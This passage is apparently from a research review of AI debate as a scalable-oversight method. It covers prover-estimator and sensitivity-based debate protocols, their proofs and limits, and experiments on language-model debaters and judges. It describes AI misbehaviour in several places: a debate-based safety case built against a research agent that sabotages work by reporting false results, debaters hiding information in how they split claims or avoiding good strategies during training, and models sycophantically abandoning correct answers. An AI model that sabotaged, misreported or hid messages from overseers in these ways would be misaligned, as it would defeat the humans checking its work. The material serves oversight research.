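The result must also not be too sensitive to small errors in uncertain human judgements. The judge tolerates small errors in the probabilities a debater reports, such as a 75% chance that a person would find a certain study flawed. A thousand such errors in the same direction might change the result, even if one would not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that changing every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times δ. The number of human judgements their protocol needs grows with the square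 of K.

### Betting on where the opponent is wrong

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into sub-claims but changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find a flaw.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
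2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the claim that Alice split. She gains if it differs from the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
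6. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimate.

Suppose Alice splits a claim into ten sub-claims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of being true and also that they are certainly not all true. Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low. If a judge decides straight away whether that sub-claim is true, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing, and Bob has rejected the argument without finding the flaw.

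This leaves an honest Alice with little to gain. If all ten sub-claims are true and Bob gives the same estimates, she gains only 0.1 points from a claim that he has wrongly rejected outright. With 1,000 sub-claims, he could rate each at 99.9%, and she would gain only 0.001 points. The protocol makes later rewards larger to compensate, but larger rewards are enough only if small errors about the sub-claims cannot produce a large error about the claim.

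Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split into sub-claims ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. For ten sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 10. The original version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

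Alice does best by answering honestly if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim. With only an unstable argument, she loses on average even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

The guarantee has other limits. It covers Alice's average performance over many questions, so she may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to keep adapting to her during training. He also has to consider every combination of answers. In the proof, the bound on his computation includes a factor that grows eightfold with each additional sub-claim and is about a billion for ten sub-claims.

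### Choosing a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a test of the argument's structure. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers to sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit on how sensitive a split may be.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into sub-claims and answers each of them. Her answers must imply her original answer under the agreed rule, or she loses.
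3. Bob calculates how sensitive the split is. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to it, and they return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the sub-claim they have reached. Alice wins if her answer matches the judgement, and otherwise Bob wins.

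Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but he never has to know which sub-claim is false. In the 2018 proposal, he had to find the flaw himself, which may be much harder than it was for Alice to create it.

The measure in step 3 is fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more, so that the weights of all the blocks containing any one sub-claim add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the largest total weight that these limits allow:

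maximise Σ w(B) over all sensitive blocks B, subject to w(B) ≥ 0 for every B, and Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i, for every sub-claim i.

This is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to maximise and the limits are simple sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives weights t(i) to the sub-claims instead:

minimise Σ t(i) over all sub-claims i, subject to t(i) ≥ 0 for every i, and Σ t(i) ≥ 1 over the members of B, for every sensitive block B.

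Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight t(i). If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because reversing them all corrects the conclusion. The weights in this block add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a wrong answer, even though he does not know where they are.

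Alice then has to defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. If every split has sensitivity at most ρ, she loses a debate of depth d with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and has a sufficiently robust argument always wins. The judge can therefore run the debate many times and reject the answer if Alice loses even once. This takes on the order of ρᵈ runs, multiplied by a factor that depends on how certain the judge wants to be.

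Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their revised paper that fractional block sensitivity and stability are the same condition, so both protocols cover the same arguments. But Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to each question separately, and in their protocol each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does.

### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose Alice claims that a majority (at least 50) of the 99 published papers on a topic support some statistical assumption. Each sub-claim is that a particular paper is sound and supports the assumption.

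If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, at least 17 of those answers must be wrong for her conclusion that a majority support it to be false. Every set of 17 among the 66 is therefore a sensitive block. Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 no weight, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and all the papers together have a weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice is lying about the majority and Bob checks one paper at random in proportion to these weights, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking one she has misreported.

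If Alice says exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong answer overturns the majority. Bob then has to give each of the 50 papers a weight of 1, so ρ is 50, and his chance of picking the one wrong answer may be only 2%.

The table shows what this means for a debate of depth 3 in which every split has the same sensitivity. The last column gives the number of runs that ensures at least a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion.

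| Papers claimed to support it | Wrong answers needed to overturn the majority | ρ | ρ³ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 | 485 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 58.5 | 174 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 22 |

Suppose the sensitivity limit is 4 and only 49 papers support the assumption. Alice could create a false majority by misreporting one paper, but her split would be far too sensitive. To stay within the limit, she has to claim that at least 66 papers support the assumption, which means misreporting at least 17.

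The limit also rules out some honest arguments. If 60 papers support the assumption, a majority does support it, but Alice cannot win with this argument because its ρ is 5.5. Her loss would show only that she had no sufficiently robust argument of this kind, not that the majority is against the assumption.

The calculation assumes the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently each time. An honest Alice then has an 83% chance of losing at least one of the 174 runs. The judge could forgive a few losses, but a dishonest Alice may be caught in only 1.7% of runs, so it would take many more runs to tell the two apart.

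Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse this trade-off for a person who questions a single LLM. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. They point out that proofs about debate usually treat human judgements as correct by definition, whereas their analysis allows the person to make mistakes when checking.

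### Why nobody can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no protocol can substantially reduce the number of human judgements needed. If every split in an argument of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a procedure that is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the human judgements are, must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ times. For 95% reliability at depth 3, this means at least 53 times when Alice claims 66 papers at each split and 112,500 times when she claims 50.

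The proof compares two sets of human judgements that lead to opposite conclusions but differ only on questions that are unlikely to be asked during the procedure. Unless one of those questions is asked, the procedure cannot distinguish the two sets. This holds even if the procedure has access to the whole argument and Bob honestly helps the judge.

The count includes the judge's own judgements and any that Bob consults. Doubly-efficient debate could require only one judgement from the judge, but the debaters would have to work through the entire argument, which contains 970,299 final claims if each of three successive splits has 99 parts.

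The bound assumes that all the final questions are different. If they were all the same question, one answer would be enough. It also assumes that debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for judgements. Some powerful methods for checking computations avoid this restriction by using the computation's code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

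*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method that uses a similar condition but has no second debater. One version requires the result to survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements. Li and colleagues calculate that a result that survives errors in any 5% of the judgements, for example, has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 20. However, Chen and colleagues' method requires the whole computation to be fixed at the start, while Alice can decide how to split a claim when she reaches it.

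### How many claims could Alice withdraw?

Li and colleagues do not discuss retraction, but one can infer from their example how many retractions a conclusion would survive. If Alice claims 66 papers, she could later withdraw any 16 and still have a majority, but if she claims 50, she could not withdraw any without losing it.

How many papers Alice can withdraw depends on how withdrawn papers are counted. If she stops claiming that a paper supports the assumption, it could count as a paper that doesn't support it, or it could drop out of the vote. If withdrawn papers drop out, she could withdraw 32, because 34 of the remaining 67 would still be a majority.

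Withdrawing papers makes the conclusion more fragile even when it still holds. Suppose withdrawn papers count against the assumption. After one withdrawal, Alice has 65 papers and ρ rises to 4.1, so her argument no longer meets a limit of 4. After 16 withdrawals, ρ is 50. Anyone who relied on the original verdict would need to know how many papers she has withdrawn since, as well as whether a majority remains.

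A conclusion can have a low ρ and still not survive withdrawals. Suppose everyone agrees that the largest study decides the matter and the other 98 papers do not count. Then ρ is only 1, since Bob knows where to look, but Alice loses her conclusion if she withdraws that study. ρ measures how easily errors can be hidden, which matches how well a conclusion survives withdrawals only when the sub-claims count about equally.

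Even in an equal vote, a conclusion can survive fewer withdrawals than it seems to if the papers supporting it share a premise. Suppose 20 of the 66 papers use the same data set, and Alice withdraws her claim that the data set is reliable. A stability adjustment that tracked this dependence would make her withdraw all 20 papers. Only 46 would be left, so one withdrawal would overturn a conclusion that seemed able to survive 16.

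The guarantee that Bob can catch a false conclusion still holds, because it allows for errors that occur together. But Bob can't identify the weak point from ρ = 3.9 alone. If Alice listed the reliability of the data set as a separate sub-claim, ρ would rise to 4.9, and Bob would pick that sub-claim about a fifth of the time. Shared premises can also make an argument easier to check, since one judgement about the data set covers 20 papers. A protocol would have to get debaters to declare such premises, but a dishonest debater has a reason to leave them out.

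### Honest mistakes and reused verdicts

Neither protocol lets a debater retract a claim. The proofs do not need retraction, since their honest debater answers every sub-claim correctly. A real debater might sincerely misreport one of the 66 papers. Her conclusion would still be true, and the other 65 papers would be more than enough to support it. But if Bob picks that paper, she cannot withdraw it and rely on the rest. If she admits the mistake, her answers become inconsistent and she loses.

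If Alice repeats the same mistake in all 174 runs, Bob has a 93% chance of picking the paper at least once. If she admits the mistake when this happens, she almost always fails. If she keeps defending it, she may lose only 16% of the time, because Bob still has to pick a wrong answer in each of the next two rounds. The conclusion tolerates 16 errors, but the rules favour a debater who hides an error over one who corrects it.

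Free withdrawal would not solve this, because a dishonest Alice could withdraw whichever false paper Bob picked, claim it again in the next run, and never lose. A better rule might make withdrawals permanent across runs and test whether the remaining papers still meet the limit. Honest debaters could then correct a few mistakes if they started with papers to spare. Li and colleagues do not analyse such a rule, so it would need a new proof.

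Nobody should reuse a sub-claim just because it supported a winning conclusion. On the same figures, Alice may have an 84% chance of winning all 174 runs even with one particular false paper on her list. The runs therefore provide good evidence that a majority of papers support the assumption, but very little evidence about paper number 12.

Reusing whole verdicts is safer, but their errors still add up. If a later argument depends on ten verdicts all being right, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. An argument that takes a majority vote over many verdicts would be much more reliable.

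Prover-estimator debate has an additional problem because its guarantee holds only on average. If 990 of 1,000 verdicts are right, a verdict chosen at random for reuse has a 99% chance of being correct. But a dishonest debater who knows which ten are wrong can build a later argument on those.

### What else the debate tells the judge

Doubly-efficient debate tolerates small biases, which can also affect what the judge learns besides the answer. Holland and colleagues study a debater who uses these biases to reveal information about a hidden hypothesis that is irrelevant to the question.

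One biased report reveals almost nothing, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is hard to distinguish from a fair coin after ten tosses but easy to distinguish after 100,000. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose looking for discrepancies that persist across several rounds. This leaves less room for steady biases but gives the judge more work, and the debate may still reveal other information.

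Li and colleagues' protocol seems to leave Alice similar freedom, since she may have several ways to split a claim that all stay within the limit and can choose between them for reasons unrelated to the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list information hidden in sub-claims as an unsolved problem for prover-estimator debate. Someone who reads many debates to reuse their results would be especially exposed to such hidden information, even if every verdict was correct.

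### When verdicts only have to be right on average

These limits matter less if people use verdicts only to train a model. Honesty is the better strategy as long as the judge picks the honest side more than half the time, so training can favour it even if one verdict in ten is wrong, provided the model cannot predict which verdicts are wrong. If the judge always makes the same mistake about a certain kind of question, training will teach the model to exploit that mistake.

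*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* builds on this idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
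2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps this fraction below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with an error rate of at most ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

None of these claims depends on any particular verdict being final. The fourth holds only in a setting where serious harm takes many bad actions. In this setting, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. Debates about its answers and actions provide the reward for further training.

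The paper itself needs a stricter check because people will act on it. The company trains a separate version of the model to assess it, holds several debates, and uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, only about one in 1,000 false papers would pass ten debates. But more debates would not help much if the paper contains a flaw that no debater can find or that human judges consistently overlook. True but misleading statements might also pass.

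They do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They do not know how to show that the relevant arguments are stable, or how to make sure debaters do not deliberately avoid good strategies during training. The case also fails in settings where a few errors could do great harm, because a low average error rate is not enough there.

The company resets the data centre after each paper to stop the agent from spreading a harmful plan over several sessions, because the argument works only if errors from different sessions cannot combine. If later debates built on a growing collection of verdicts, errors would carry over from session to session, so the collection would need a much stronger guarantee than the one that makes debate useful for training.

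## Experiments with language-model debaters and judges

The guarantees for debate protocols assume an honest debater who sticks to its true answers, and most also assume a judge who makes no mistakes. But language-model debaters often give up correct answers under pressure, and language-model judges may change a verdict because the arguments came in a different order.

Earlier experiments mostly tested whether debate helps a weaker judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helps when the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot see. Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters lacked this advantage.

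### A commitment store for language models

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, language models debate on PERSUASIO, a platform that gives each debater a commitment store based on Prakken's rules. A debater writes up to five sentences per turn. A language model labels each sentence as a claim, a reason, a "why" challenge, a question, a concession or a retraction, and further model calls update the store. A debate without a winner counts as a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person takes part.

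Thirteen students and nine AI systems held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The AI systems were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions: the plain model, a team of specialised agents, and the same team with a database of arguments. Crowdworkers compared excerpts and picked the speaker they found more persuasive.

The crowdworkers ranked all nine AI systems above every student. Under the formal rules, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places in the published table. The GPT-4o team with the database ranked first with the crowdworkers but thirteenth under the formal rules. The rankings have no confidence intervals and many pairs of debaters never met, so individual places mean little. Still, the debaters who most impressed the crowdworkers often didn't do best under the formal rules.

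These debates do not establish that the models kept track of the claims that bound them. The study does not report how often the stores were accurate, or how often debaters retracted a claim when they could not answer a challenge to it. It tested the labelling on 60 sentences, ten of each kind, and the models reached an F1 score of about 0.6, where 1 means no missed or wrong labels. Many errors confused "why" challenges with other questions, which does not affect the stores because neither move changes them. But GPT-4o still scored only about 0.75 when these two types were excluded. A missed retraction leaves a debater bound to a statement it has given up, and a falsely detected one frees it from a statement it still holds.

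The stores can also fail to record a change in what a debater claims. Before the platform adds a claim, a model checks whether the store already contains a similar one, and if it does, the platform discards the new claim. Suppose a debater claims that the state should pay for emergency care, and later that it should pay for all care. If the model treats these as similar, the store keeps only the weaker claim, and the opponent cannot hold the debater to the stronger one.

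Each AI debater also decides for itself whether it has made the concession or retraction that loses the debate, so one that never admits defeat can't do worse than a draw. The instructions encourage this, because in the team versions the agent that picks the sentences is given a ranking that lists conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. The researchers acknowledge that some models may simply be more willing to concede than others, and that a neutral adjudicator might produce different results.

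*R-Debater* (2025) gives a debater an "argumentative memory" from which it retrieves material that fits its side. This resembles a commitment store, but it helps the debater argue consistently for its side, whereas a commitment store lets the opponent hold the debater to what it has said. Under the paper's definition, every statement in a debate must either support the speaker's position or rebut the opponent's, so concessions are not allowed.

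### Giving up a correct answer

A judge could learn little about the truth from even an accurate store if debaters concede for bad reasons. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a single argument makes a model abandon a correct answer. Each of seven models wrote arguments for the wrong options of multiple-choice questions, then answered the same questions in a new session. When a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it one of the arguments for a wrong option and asked again.

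Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97.3%. Longer arguments made little difference on average. The rates rose for every model when the researchers also told it that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. GPT-5.1's rate, for example, rose to 30.4%.

This result raises a concern about cross-examination, which relies on quoting a debater's earlier answers. In this experiment, the model's earlier argument was one it had been told to write, for an answer it would not have chosen. If an honest debater gives way when such an argument is quoted, it gives up a true claim to stay consistent with something it never endorsed.

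In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) examined which correct answers models give up. They asked eight models 200 questions, and a scripted user then insisted three times on a different answer. In most conversations, the user also appealed to authority, popularity, emotion or the like. For questions with a known answer, the user's answer was always wrong. The models ended up adopting it in 1.3% of conversations about established facts and 29.7% of conversations about logic puzzles that took many clues to check.

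The puzzles came in pairs with the same clues but different questions. In one version, a single clue was enough to refute the user's answer, and the models accepted that answer 6.4% of the time. In the other, refuting it took 4 to 16 clues. Most of the models that accepted the user's answer on these harder questions could not reliably solve them. They accepted it 35.5% of the time on questions they usually got wrong, and 3.5% of the time on questions they usually got right.

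A concession on a hard point may therefore mean only that the debater could not check it. This is a problem for the 2019 rule that a judge can treat as true whatever both debaters accept, because debate is most useful for claims that take a lot of work to check. More computation helps, at least on puzzles. On the harder questions, two of the models gave in 19.2% and 12.5% of the time without reasoning, but never with maximum reasoning.

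Across all the questions, the models agreed with the user at some point in 16.5% of conversations, but at the end of only 13.2%. So in about a fifth of the conversations where a model gave in, it had taken the concession back by the last turn. A cumulative protocol would still have held the model to that concession, while Hamblin's rules would have removed it from the model's commitments.

What counts as a concession is also not obvious. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), small models answer a question, are told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and write a reply before answering again. The study separately counts replies that open with "You're right" or an apology but keep the correct answer. A program that updates a commitment store from the wording alone would record these replies as concessions, although the answer has not changed.

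The rates at which models change their answers depend heavily on how researchers apply the pressure. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false counter-claims reversed 13% to 27.5% of answers that had been correct. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares twelve new wordings with a standard one in three small models. On average the new wordings lowered the rate by 13 to 29 percentage points, though only 23 to 37 questions per model were usable. A judge therefore can't use any single figure to decide how far to trust a concession. All these results concern binding claims, since they measure how long a model stands by an answer. They also count against reusing a claim just because a debater conceded it.

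### When debaters may change their answers

Most debate experiments assign each debater a side and keep it there. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the models change sides. Two models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each turn of the protocol goes as follows:

1. Each model reads the other's last argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
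2. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports how confident it is.
3. Each writes a new argument.

The exchange stops when the models agree, or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the transcript and answers the question. In the comparison debates, neither model could change its answer, so every debate ended in disagreement.

The experiment used 620 cases from three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions. In each case, one model started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The model pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and the judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Averaged over all combinations, the judges were right 62.1% of the time after Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% after debate. They were right 57.0% of the time when they read independent arguments from both models, and 19.6% with no help.

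The protocol's advantage over ordinary debate was 21.3 percentage points with GLM and Kimi but only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than the protocol did, but this requires knowing which model is better. The protocol seems to help weak judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude as debaters, the stronger judges did about three points better with ordinary debate.

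Jiang and colleagues also published how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer. The rates in the table, calculated from these figures, show how often a model switched answers in a given turn when its current answer was right and when it was wrong.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
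| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its retractions carried practically no information about the truth. Kimi's retractions carried some, which may help explain why its pair did better.

The models' stated confidence does not seem to have been much more informative. Jiang and colleagues scored it by the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and counted "high" confidence as 0.75. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 on turns it ended with the right answer and 0.56 on turns it ended with the wrong one. The actual scores were 0.07 to 0.14 for right answers and 0.41 to 0.55 for wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues read this as good calibration on correct moves, but a model that is confident nearly all the time would produce almost the same pattern.

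The two models came to agree in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. In effect, the models rather than the judge settled the question for that exchange. But given GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, about 40% of the answers that GPT-4o and Claude agreed on must have been wrong, and about 30% for GLM and Kimi. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on a wrong answer about 60% of the time. These rates apply to questions on which the models initially disagreed, but those are the questions for which people need a debate. An answer agreed on in this way would be a poor premise for a later debate.

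The comparison also does not isolate the effect of letting models retract claims. In Disagreement Resolution, models may change their answers, but they are also instructed to look for the truth together instead of defending a side, and the discussion stops when they agree. Any of these differences could explain the result. No published experiment seems to have varied only the retraction rule. Such an experiment could have the same models compete over the same questions before the same judge, changing only whether they may withdraw a claim and the penalty for doing so.

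*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater an answer to defend, but also instructs it to "adopt valid points" and converge on the best-supported conclusion. A debater that follows both instructions may have to argue for an answer it has just helped to refute.

### Judges who change their minds

In Disagreement Resolution, the judge has little left to do. Carro and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the debaters hold their positions and the judge may change her mind. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. Each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. Carro and colleagues required each copy to keep to one coherent line of argument throughout, because they feared that models trained to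 be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position.

The judges chose a statement before and after the debate. In the main human condition, about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The table compares their accuracy with that of AI judges with no assigned belief.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
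|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Debate helped people, but a single adviser did not. People who questioned one model arguing for one answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the people who read debates started unusually low (the other human groups in the study began between 50% and 52%), so some of their improvement may just be a return to a more typical level.

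The paper's title is also easy to misread. Most of the AI judges had few mistakes to correct, and all except Gemma were right far more often than people, both before and after the debate. To test whether AI judges could correct a mistake, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly measure how strictly a model follows instructions, since the judges had to argue from the assigned belief and also revise it if the debate gave them good reasons.

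One part of the study comes close to testing whether a result is safe to reuse. Some people read a debate, such as one about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit extends to related questions, but the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the readers may have been guessing. The test also measures what readers learned about the topic, not whether a particular claim from the debate holds up in a second debate.

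Keeping only the verdicts that people felt sure about improved accuracy somewhat. People who had read a debate on the question they were judging were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident, and someone who reused only those would still be relying on a wrong verdict a quarter of the time.

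Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debate before deciding. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges changed their answers 25.1% of the time, and 53.8% of the time if the panel had to reach a consensus. The consensus requirement settled the question by making dissenters give way, including those who were correct, and it lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without the requirement, minority judges assigned a true belief abandoned the correct answer more often (25.8%) than those assigned a false belief adopted it (17.7%). In panels that mixed models and personas, this pattern reversed.

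None of the debaters in these experiments, or in those of Jiang and colleagues, had trained on the debate game. Irving and colleagues' defence of their strict rules applies to debaters at the end of training, so these results do not directly test it.

### Repeating a claim

A debater who has lost a point may make it again. The available evidence on whether this persuades a judge comes from other settings.

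*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives language models conflicting information from sources of different credibility. The models tended to favor a government source over a social media account when each supplied one table, but tended to favor the account when its table appeared twice, even though the repetition added no new evidence. Instructions to pay attention to credibility and repetition weakened the effect but did not remove it.

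*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested language models in simulated social media feeds. Gemma-3-4b rated statements as more true when it had seen them before, and its truth ratings rose more than its ratings of how interesting or important the statements were. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly.

Repetition can also persuade the model that has to answer the claim. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a user who only repeated the same answer persuaded the model in 15.0% of conversations across all question types. Fallacies and emotional appeals did slightly worse. The 15.0% figure includes personal choices with no correct answer, on which the models gave in most of the time, so it overstates how often repetition makes a model abandon a known fact.

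These findings give designers another reason to limit repetition, besides ensuring that a dialogue ends. The debaters' instructions in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* already warn of penalties for repetition. But no published experiment seems to have measured whether a debater gains by restating a claim that it has withdrawn or that its opponent has refuted. If it does, the claim is not settled in practice, even if the rules treat it as settled.

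### Reruns and speaking order

A verdict that might change if the judge saw the same material again is a weak basis for later debates, so the simplest check is to rerun the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that this check can be misleading, because some AI judges agree with themselves almost perfectly on a rerun and are still severely biased towards answers in one position. A judge that always picks the answer presented first will give the same verdict on every rerun, but the opposite verdict if the answers are swapped.

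Such biases vary between models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first of two responses on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. But for both judges, the order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions. A judge can therefore look balanced overall when its biases on different questions cancel out.

Those judges compared finished responses. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests a setting closer to debate, in which AI judges decide legal cases after reading arguments from two AI advocates. Eight of the judge models had a significant bias towards one position in the order. Reversing the order also changed individual decisions in ways that no consistent bias explained. These unpredictable changes are harder for designers to correct than a consistent preference for the first speaker.

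Carro and colleagues prepared each debate in both orders to reduce such biases. This makes the average accuracy fairer, but a single verdict may still depend on the order. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of the story. It was designed to test manipulative styles of argument, such as jargon and padding, which shifted judgements about 9 percentage points towards the side that used them.

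Swapping the order of a finished transcript tests only the judge. *When Order Matters* (2026) points out that when debaters take turns, changing the speaking order also changes what they say, because each responds to what came before. The effect may fade as the debate goes on. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three AI agents discussed political topics in all six possible orders. Their early attitudes leaned towards those of whichever partisan agent spoke first, but by the closing remarks the speaking order mostly made no difference.

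Nobody seems to have rerun whole debates with the same question, debaters and judge to count how often the verdict changes. This basic test of whether verdicts are safe to reuse would take fairly little compute, but it would not catch every problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that verdicts can change when a different model judges, and that asking the same judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. Li and colleagues' protocol relies on many runs to expose a false answer, but extra runs cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.
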